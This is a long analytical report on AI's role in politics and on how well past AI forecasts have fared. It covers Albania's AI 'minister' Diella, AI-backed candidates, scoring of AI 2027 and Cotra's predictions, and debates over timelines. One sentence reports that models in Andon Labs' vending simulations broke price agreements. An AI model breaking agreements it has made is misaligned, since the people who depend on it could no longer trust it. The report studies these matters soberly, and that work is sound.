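Large numbers of comments are not new either. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments a US regulator received on internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that one student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. As with coordinated AI accounts on social media, the number of comments measures how much was produced, not how much influence it had. Officials who know how easy comments are to produce have good reason to ignore the count.

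Complicated laws are harder to draft, because the writer has to know how a new clause will interact with old ones, how courts will interpret it and which version a majority will support. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write and revise laws. It expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster, though a faster process could still produce worse laws.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this sort, but policy advice also depends on judgement, and in Epoch AI's tests even the best models did worst at work involving judgement.

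Officials can take advice from AI without anyone's permission. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Critics, who knew about this only because he had mentioned it, objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. If an official always accepts an AI's recommendations, the AI has much of the official's power, so AI could gain influence in politics without a change in the law or a public decision. Governments rarely publish records that would show how often officials reject an AI's advice.

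### Negotiating

The best-known results come from a board game and an experiment. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often break them, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind had an AI write statements intended to win agreement within small groups whose members held different views on political questions. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

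Coalition and treaty negotiations have no fixed rules or agreed score, and the parties have to deal with each other for years. The models that broke price agreements in Andon Labs' vending simulations would quickly lose a coalition partner's trust. Even a trustworthy AI could only propose terms, because only somebody with the authority to sign can bind a party or a state. AI's ability to negotiate in real politics is largely untested, and a government that wanted to test it would probably do so in private.

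### Ministers and candidates

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister to keep corruption out of public contracts. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, explains that Albania's information agency had first built Diella as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept the legal power.

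There is little sign that Diella has decided anything important, and its role looks closer to a spokesperson's than a minister's. The economy minister described AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an Albanian government release. Diella introduced the government's new purchasing system in a video message, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports. Rama said at the presentation that technology would support every step but humans would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

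The appointment also did not end suspicions of corruption. After Diella's first year, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over alleged bid-rigging. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls the minister a smokescreen. The allegations are about people at the agency, so they are not evidence that the AI was corrupt or incompetent, but they do show that an AI minister can achieve little if the people around it control the contracts. Albanians had no vote on Diella, since Rama appointed it after a general election.

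Voters elsewhere have had a say on candidates who promised to follow an AI.

| Candidate or party | What the AI was for | Who would have held office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda, mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | Analysing city data and residents' requests to guide policy | Matsuda | About 4,000 votes (9%), last of three |
| Synthetic Party, Danish parliament, 2022 | A chatbot served as the party's leader and stated its policies | Human members | Too few signatures to get on the ballot |
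| "AI Steve", UK parliament, 2024 | Talking to voters and turning their ideas into policies | Steve Endacott, a businessman | 179 votes (0.3%) |
| "VIC", mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Making the mayor's decisions | Victor Miller, who promised to carry them out | 327 votes (3%) |

These results don't clearly show that voters rejected AI, because little-known candidates without a major party usually do badly with or without it. Comparing these candidates with similar novelty candidates in the same elections would be a better test. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, used an AI avatar to answer thousands of voters' questions when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He won over 150,000 votes, and the next year he won a seat in the upper house of parliament. His success suggests that voters can accept a candidate who uses AI heavily, but Anno made his own decisions, so it doesn't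 suggest that they would accept one who obeys an AI.

The law in most places bars AI from holding office. A member of the US House of Representatives, for example, must be at least 25 years old and have been a citizen for seven years. But no election law stops a human winner from doing whatever a chatbot recommends, as Miller promised to do. The obstacle to that arrangement is that voters must consent to it, and very few have done so far.

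### Where each task stands on the four levels

The four levels of competence set out earlier apply to whole campaigns, but they can also describe single tasks.

| Task | Level reached by December 2026 | Main limit | Change by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading voters | Outcompetes skilled humans in paid text conversations, but evidence from real campaigns is lacking | Reaching voters, and public consent | Likely: agents run text outreach with occasional rescues |
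| Making campaign material | Helps a human | Public consent | Likely: agents make and test adverts from a short brief |
| Raising money | Outcompetes canvassers in paid text conversations, but does poorly when it has to find donors | Finding donors | Plausible: agents raise useful sums from existing supporters |
| Drafting laws and comments | Matches typical humans on short letters and helps with laws | Ability, for complicated laws | Plausible: agents draft routine bills without rescue |
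| Advising officials | Helps a human | Ability, where judgement matters | Likely: much wider use, though outsiders may not see it |
| Negotiating | Does well in games, but is untested in real politics | Ability, trust and legal authority | Plausible: agents prepare offers for human negotiators |
| Holding office | None | Law | Very unlikely, except as a title like Diella's |

Whole campaigns could reach the second level sooner than the table suggests, because that level requires only a single local campaign and allows occasional rescues. Thousands of local elections take place every year, and only one candidate has to be willing. The law is no obstacle, because the candidate would still be a person. A campaign will probably meet this standard by the end of 2028, though perhaps without the public log needed to prove it.

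The third level, at which at least half of an AI's 20 candidates must do as well as past results predict, is easier than it sounds. If campaigning has almost no persuasive effect in general elections, even a mediocre manager's candidates will get roughly the predicted share of the vote, so an AI could pass without being good at running campaigns. Primaries and non-partisan local races would be a better test, because voters can't rely on party to choose between candidates.

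The top level has the opposite problem. It requires a gain of two percentage points over 50 races, which is a lot for any campaign manager. If results typically differ from predictions by five points for other reasons, a comparison of 50 AI-managed campaigns with 50 human-managed ones has a standard error of

5 × √(2/50) = 1 point.

If an AI really were two points better, the comparison would then produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. The United States has two rounds of November elections left in which to run such a comparison before the end of 2028.

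## How earlier short-range forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for the end of 2028 yet, but many earlier AI forecasts that looked about five years ahead or less have now come due. Most of them concern test scores and company revenue. Few are about AI working independently, and almost none are about AI running a business, so they are better evidence of how forecasters go wrong than of when AI will be able to run one.

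### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to having given a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open maths problem by December 2027. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, so his score is

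(0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86,

which is close to the worst possible. One such score proves little, because this will sometimes happen to a well-calibrated forecaster too.

The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of the error. A forecaster who expects everything too early can have the same average score as one who expects everything too late, even though they need opposite corrections. For numerical forecasts, the ratio of the outcome to the forecast shows both the size and the direction of the error.

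A common mistake is to score only the forecasts that everyone remembers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five settled by September had come true. The annual State of AI Report has a complete record of its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Even a complete record doesn't measure skill by itself, since forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions.

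### Kokotajlo's story about 2026

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Collier (2026) went through the story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work as agents in groups that check each other's work. All of this happened at roughly the times he gave. He also predicted that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026.

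He underestimated how many people would use chatbots. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to them regularly in 2026, but by his own account the real number is in the billions. The hype also fades in 2024 as unrealistic expectations fail to come true, and chatbots gain users more slowly because most people who enjoy them already use them. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" so far* (2025), a post on LessWrong, rates this 2024 prediction among his worst, but a reader replied that it was "completely on the money". Both judgments were possible because the story never defined "hype".

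Kokotajlo did much worse on propaganda and politics. In his story, AI propaganda surged from 2024, and campaigns used AI trained to shift opinion before an election that Kamala Harris won. By 2026, Western liberals and conservatives were using separate technology, each with its own censorship. In reality, Donald Trump won in 2024, and the internet didn't split this way. AI adverts became common in US campaigns only in 2026, and people still chose the messages. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, but he doesn't know by how much, because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot suggests that at least one form of AI persuasion is much weaker than he feared.

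The LessWrong post grades 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. The share fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and found the technical claims more accurate than the social ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same difference and attributes it to forecasters having a steady trend to extend for AI's abilities but not for how voters or governments will react.

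Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has an impressive record, but it is famous partly because so much of it came true. If a hundred people had written similar scenarios that year, the best one would look impressive even if nobody had much forecasting skill. His next scenario, *AI 2027*, is a fairer test because it was famous before the dates it made predictions about.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

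Ajeya Cotra came third in a survey of 421 people with the forecasts she made in December 2024 for the end of 2025. According to her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion in annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve), and they reached about $30.5 billion.

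More than half of that error probably came from an outdated starting point. The survey put revenue at about $4.5 billion, so she was expecting growth of about 3.8 times. The true figure at the end of 2024 seems to have been nearer $6.4 billion. The same growth from there gives

6.4 × (17 / 4.5) ≈ $24 billion,

which is too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. Forecasters can avoid this kind of mistake by checking the latest figure before they extend a trend.

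Planned Obsolescence (2026) revised a January forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. By March 2026, the January median of 24 hours seemed much too low, and the new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week means 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the revision is so far too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The comparison is rough and December isn't over, but the January forecast currently looks closer than the revision.

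She also chose two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier one by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. The table summarises how she graded these forecasts in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
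| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Maths Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch: the maths is good enough, the writing perhaps not |

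Her Brier score depends on how one judges the party, the four-minute film and the maths paper. If AI is judged to have managed the party and the film but not the paper, she scores an excellent 0.04. If it is judged to have managed only the paper, she scores 0.22, barely better than answering 50% every time. The AI models that helped her with the grading gave different verdicts on the party.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. But she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which she thinks favours AI. She found progress only roughly on track for the logistics tasks, which are the most like running a shop because the AI has to keep to a budget and deal with suppliers and guests. Every part of organising a birthday party seemed feasible for AI, but she knew of no documented case of AI doing all of it. She thought AI's poor reliability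 and judgement would be a serious obstacle to organising the wedding.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI taking over AI research during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised this estimate to between 70 and 90% in August. The increase may be partly because the new grading left out the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of those forecasts was for a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model had reached only 74.5%.

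The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Its early predictions about agents were good. It predicted that the assistants of mid-2025 would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable and little used, and that coding agents would change programmers' work sooner.

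The forecast did worse on politics. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have brought the country's AI companies together in one project, which hasn't happened. Its largest error was about public attention to AI, although the forecasters now wonder whether they chose a bad survey to measure it.

A single figure for the pace of progress hides large differences between measures. In February the 80% time horizon was almost exactly on the path implied by the scenario's model. But that path rises steeply, to about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably only 4 to 10 hours. Based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues think AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. So the scenario was far too fast on one measure and too slow on the other, even though the two should be closely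 related.

The forecasters have also moved their own dates a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using. In November, the METR assessment implied that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This is some evidence that the model's range was too narrow, though good forecasters also sometimes see outcomes they considered this unlikely.

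### Khoja and Ren's probabilities

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, attached probabilities and deadlines to dozens of questions. They gave a 90% chance that AI would have a 50% time horizon of at least eight hours on software tasks by March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within two months, though METR's confidence interval for it started at 5.3 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview in April started at 8.5 hours, which leaves little doubt that the threshold was passed. Their Brier score on this question is 0.01, but the question was easy because the best model was already near five hours and would have reached eight in about five months even with a doubling time of seven months.

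They also gave a 60% chance that AI would be meaningfully better than most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. This would count as a yes if AI beat either superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) or a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found the results more consistent with AI tying superforecasters than beating them. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, professional forecasters still beat the AI systems. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) calculated that none of 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August had clearly beaten the market prices they were given.

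A system that ties with superforecasters is probably better than most trained humans, so the question's main wording favours yes. But on this evidence, AI met neither condition. Ren and Khoja score 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no.

Their most relevant forecast is still unresolved. It gives a 65% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be primarily responsible for running a successful company with at least ten human employees, over $10 million in yearly revenue and long-term business partners. The earlier forecasts, one easy success and one disputed case, provide almost no evidence of whether 65% is too high.

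### The outcomes side by side

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users | August 2021 | 2026 | Billions, by his account | Too low |
| Kokotajlo: the age of AI assistants begins | August 2021 | 2026 | It began | Little or none |
| Kokotajlo: a surge of AI propaganda and a divided internet | August 2021 | 2024–2026 | Less propaganda than he feared, and no such division | Too fast |
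| Cotra: AI revenue of $17 billion | December 2024 | December 2025 | $30.5 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.8 |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high by 10.5 points |
| *AI 2027*: $38 billion for the largest AI company | April 2025 | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| *AI 2027*: China unites its AI companies | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | Not yet | Too fast |
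| Ren and Khoja: eight-hour software tasks (90%) | December 2025 | March 2027 | Reached by April 2026 | Brier score 0.01 |
| Ren and Khoja: AI beats most trained forecasters (60%) | December 2025 | November 2026 | Disputed | Brier score 0.16 or 0.36 |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon | January 2026 | December 2026 | About 40 hours so far | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |
| Cotra's revision: over 100 hours | March 2026 | December 2026 | About 40 hours so far | Too high by a factor of at least 2.5 |
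| Cotra: AI can organise a birthday party (80%) | January 2026 | December 2026 | Unclear in August | Open |

### Larger groups of forecasters

These forecasters are well known, and some of them work together, so larger groups are a useful check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the survey that Cotra took part in. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%) and too low on the other two. The largest error was on hacking contests, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They expected revenue of $16 billion, about half the real figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

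The forecasters underestimated revenue, even though half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those with shorter and longer timelines did about equally well, so a year of good benchmark forecasts did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts had no overall bias. However, some of the measures were poor indicators of AI progress, such as a count of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

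In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had answers, on subjects including AI, war and climate. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks.

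AI researchers have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the overall pace they predicted "just right". But Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers in which the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, and AI did so less than two years after the survey.

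### Too slow on revenue, too fast on the world?

Cotra, the 421 people in the survey and *AI 2027* all underestimated revenue, and Todd reports that superforecasters did too. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. This is some evidence that forecasters underestimate revenue, but the four errors are closer to one observation than to four, because all the forecasts depend on the growth of the same few companies. If Anthropic had grown half as fast, most of the errors would have been smaller.

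Broad groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, while Cotra and *AI 2027* overestimated it for 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that survey answers on the FrontierMath benchmark changed greatly after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024.

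The claim that forecasters expect AI to work independently too soon has the least support. Suleyman expected an AI to pass his $100,000 test by mid-2025, and it didn't. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger also counts as a miss, though programmers were already using coding agents that year. But Kokotajlo was right about assistants in 2026, and *AI 2027* was right that the first agents would be unreliable. Both misses were forecasts of progress that came too early, but if errors were equally likely in either direction, two misses would fall in the same direction half the time. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will probably become a third, and three would still fall in the same direction a quarter of the time.

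Forecasters have more clearly expected change too early in politics and public opinion. They overestimated propaganda and public concern, and wrongly expected a divided internet and a united Chinese AI project. These errors have less in common than the ones about revenue. The pattern also comes mostly from a small group of people who think AI is extremely important, so it may be less true of forecasters in general. The attention AI received in the 2026 midterms suggests that politics could now be catching up with the forecasts.

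### Turning past errors into a correction

If a detailed scenario has been running slow, the simplest correction is to stretch the rest of it. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that *AI 2027* reaches an automated coder about 20 months after publication, in December 2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that becomes

20 / 0.75 ≈ 27 months,

or mid-2027. At 60% it becomes 33 months, or early 2028. This assumes that the pace stays constant, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development.

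Todd gives a similar rule for the leaders of AI companies, whose six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, "in two years" would mean in two to six years, so a two-year forecast made in December 2026 would point to between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032. His rule is based on only 18 months of forecasts, and he applied it to AI progress, not to AI running shops or campaigns.

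A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow should widen them. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the answers were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could turn out to be right. If errors follow a normal distribution, an interval that contains the truth half the time extends 0.674 standard deviations on each side, and a real 90% interval extends 1.645. The intervals should therefore have been

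1.645 / 0.674 ≈ 2.4

times as wide.

Suppose that in December 2026 someone is 90% sure that AI will become able to run a shop between December 2027 and December 2029, one to three years away. Making this interval 2.44 times as wide around the same midpoint would move its start to July 2026, which has already passed, so it is better to widen it using ratios. The geometric mean of one and three years is 1.73 years, and each end differs from it by a factor of 1.73. Raising that factor to the power of 2.44 gives 3.8, so the new interval runs from 1.73 / 3.8 to 1.73 × 3.8 years away, or from about May 2027 to July 2033.

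Most of the added time is at the late end, which makes sense because a project due soon can be years late but not years early. Carlini's one question is weak evidence for the exact factor, and a forecaster with a long record should use that record instead. But even a smaller factor would make a confident two-year forecast much less confident.

Shifting a forecast's median is riskier than widening its range. After underestimating progress in early 2025, Todd switched to faster trends, and most of his later forecasts improved. But he then gave a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. Cotra also seems to have overcorrected by jumping from 24 hours to over 100. When a correction rests on a few misses, a forecaster should probably move the median only part of the way and widen the range on both sides.

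## Finding what forecasters disagree about

Forecasters whose predictions start decades apart will still disagree after correcting them for past errors. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panel members answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was when AGI would arrive. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI is a commercially available system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

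The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Without the "if", the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%.

By the same calculation it is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their true median is probably in the late 2050s.

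By contrast, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. That standard is, if anything, higher than the panel's, so different definitions can't explain most of the gap.

The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches eight hours |
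|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and was within 18 minutes of the experts'. The horizon would reach eight hours after another 1.4 doublings, in about October 2026 at the fast pace or early 2027 at the slow one. The experts' forecast of 2030 therefore looks about three years too late.

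The panel had made a similar mistake in an earlier wave of the survey. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that wave closed, though the score is noisy because it represents only five problems out of 15.

These misses matter for the 2050 forecast only if the experts based it on slow progress in software. An expert who thinks coding has little to do with other white-collar work could be wrong about every coding benchmark and still have good reasons for a late date.

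### The case for one to four years

Wiblin quotes a March 2026 statement by Paul Christiano, a major contributor to AI research who works on AI governance for the US government. Speaking in a personal capacity, Christiano said that timelines of one to four years "are consistent with existing trends". He said that the world is now at around the 90th percentile of the timelines he held in 2019 and 2021, which presumably means that AI has advanced faster than in about nine-tenths of the futures he thought possible. He added that no strong quantitative indicator now shows that transformative AI is far away, so forecasters are "flying blind".

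A few years ago, people could cite AI's time horizon of a few minutes as evidence that it was nowhere near replacing people. Christiano argues that this kind of reassurance is no longer available. But a date can be consistent with the trends without being likely, and a forecaster without good evidence can't rule out 2040 either.

The AI Futures Project makes a more detailed case. In its August update, AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive by three methods, which extend trends in time horizons, in AI companies' revenue and in how much AI speeds up programmers. The forecasters prefer the last one. If U is the speed-up, they assume that U − 1 grows exponentially, so the wait is

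d × log₂((U at the target − 1) / (U now − 1)),

where d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are a speed-up of 2 now, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months,

or spring 2028. The result depends heavily on the present speed-up. With the average of 4 from Anthropic's staff survey, the wait is 13 months. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it is 44 months, and the date moves to 2030.

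All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. This is a fairly weak reason for confidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may have been biased towards their existing views without noticing. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

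Some people inside AI companies expect even faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). He has seen evidence that outsiders haven't, but his company benefits if investors believe him.

### The case for a decade or more

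The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology" that will change the world through slow adoption, as electricity and computers did. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes much knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI compresses the execution layer, but that better models won't be enough to automate deciding and delivering. They chose software because AI is strongest there and few regulations restrict its use. If AI's abilities in software haven't led to mass layoffs, they see little reason to expect mass layoffs in other fields once AI passes some threshold.

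In a shop, deciding would include choosing what to sell, and delivering would include answering to customers, staff and the tax office. Experiments with AI-run businesses fit the first half of this argument, since agents have been much worse at strategy than at routine work. But those experiments can't rule out that better models will fix the weakness. A defender of short timelines can also reply that owners can start new businesses designed around AI, with one person to sign legal documents, instead of automating existing jobs.

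In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls his and Kapoor's framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", such as AI that rapidly improves itself, though he says he isn't worried about that. *AI 2027* treats such a discontinuity as likely. According to a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two sides struggle to find a middle ground because they make different assumptions about cause and effect.

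Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defends a wide range of dates rather than a late one. In his essay for Forethought, he forecasts when AI will arrive that is capable of taking over the world and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

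Ord has two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Second, many of these people have wide ranges themselves, which listeners miss when they hear only a single year. In the distribution Ord shows for Kokotajlo, 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the chance of this happening by then is only 27%. The 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Even *AI 2027* was partly an illustration. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed scenario is more useful than a vague one but less likely to come true.

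The argument from disagreement gives all informed forecasters equal weight, which is a weakness. If experts who forecast late dates keep underestimating the next year's progress, that is a reason to give their dates less weight. The evidence that they do is mixed, because in Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025, people with short and long timelines did about equally well.

### Checking that the dispute is real

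Many of these forecasts are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Clark | AI can do all AI research by itself | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | The same | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
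| Ord | AI could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| The panel's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every desk occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The medians for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's 2028 and Ord's 2038 could both be right, because a company could stop needing programmers ten years before AI doubles the pace of science. Clark and Greenblatt, however, do disagree. None of these forecasts is about an AI running a shop, which may be much easier than outperforming the top 10% of professionals in every occupation. It may also come later than automated coding, if AI's management skills lag behind its coding skills.

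Once two people have agreed on the event, they can look for a crux, which is a question whose answer would change at least one person's forecast. A simple method is for each of them to say what they would believe if they knew the answer. Suppose Ana gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to run a shop without rescue by the end of 2028, and Ben gives 10%. Both say that they would give 60% if they knew that coding skill carries over well to management, and 5% if they knew that it doesn't. If p is the chance that it carries over, then

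forecast = 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p).

Ana's 50% implies a p of 82%, and Ben's 10% implies 9%. This is their only disagreement, so they can stop arguing about chips or regulation and look for evidence on carry-over. If Ben had said he would stay at 10% either way, carry-over would not be a crux for him, and evidence about it would not settle their disagreement.

### A sixteenfold increase in two years

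Two people commenting on *AI 2027* did something like this in spring 2025. One expected superhuman AI coders by 2030, with a 50% chance by mid-2028. The other was sure there would be none before 2030. The first asked for a disagreement that events would settle sooner, and suggested that coding time horizons would grow at least fourfold in a year. The sceptic found it hard to imagine a four-hour software task that nobody could split into one-hour tasks, and was more confident that horizons would not grow about sixteenfold in two years. They agreed that this was the crux. The first would expect superhuman coders significantly later if horizons fell behind the trend, and the sceptic would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued.

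Sixteenfold growth is four doublings, or one every six months. The best model at the time of METR's first study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of nearly an hour, so the threshold was roughly 16 hours by spring 2027. Claude Mythos Preview probably reached it in April 2026, a year early. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon leaves little doubt, since it would meet the threshold even if the starting point had been two and a half hours. The short-timelines side was clearly right on this question, and by the sceptic's own standard AGI should now look much closer.

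A third person in the discussion had said that it wasn't a crux for them. They could easily imagine a model passing METR's eight-hour tests within 21 months, but didn't expect it to do a reliable day's work as a real software engineer. A model passed the tests sooner than that, which settled the dispute for the other two people but barely changed the third person's forecast. Whether the third person is still right about real work depends on the job, but Naam's finding that horizons estimated from benchmarks are over 30 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google gives their view some support.

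### Five cruxes

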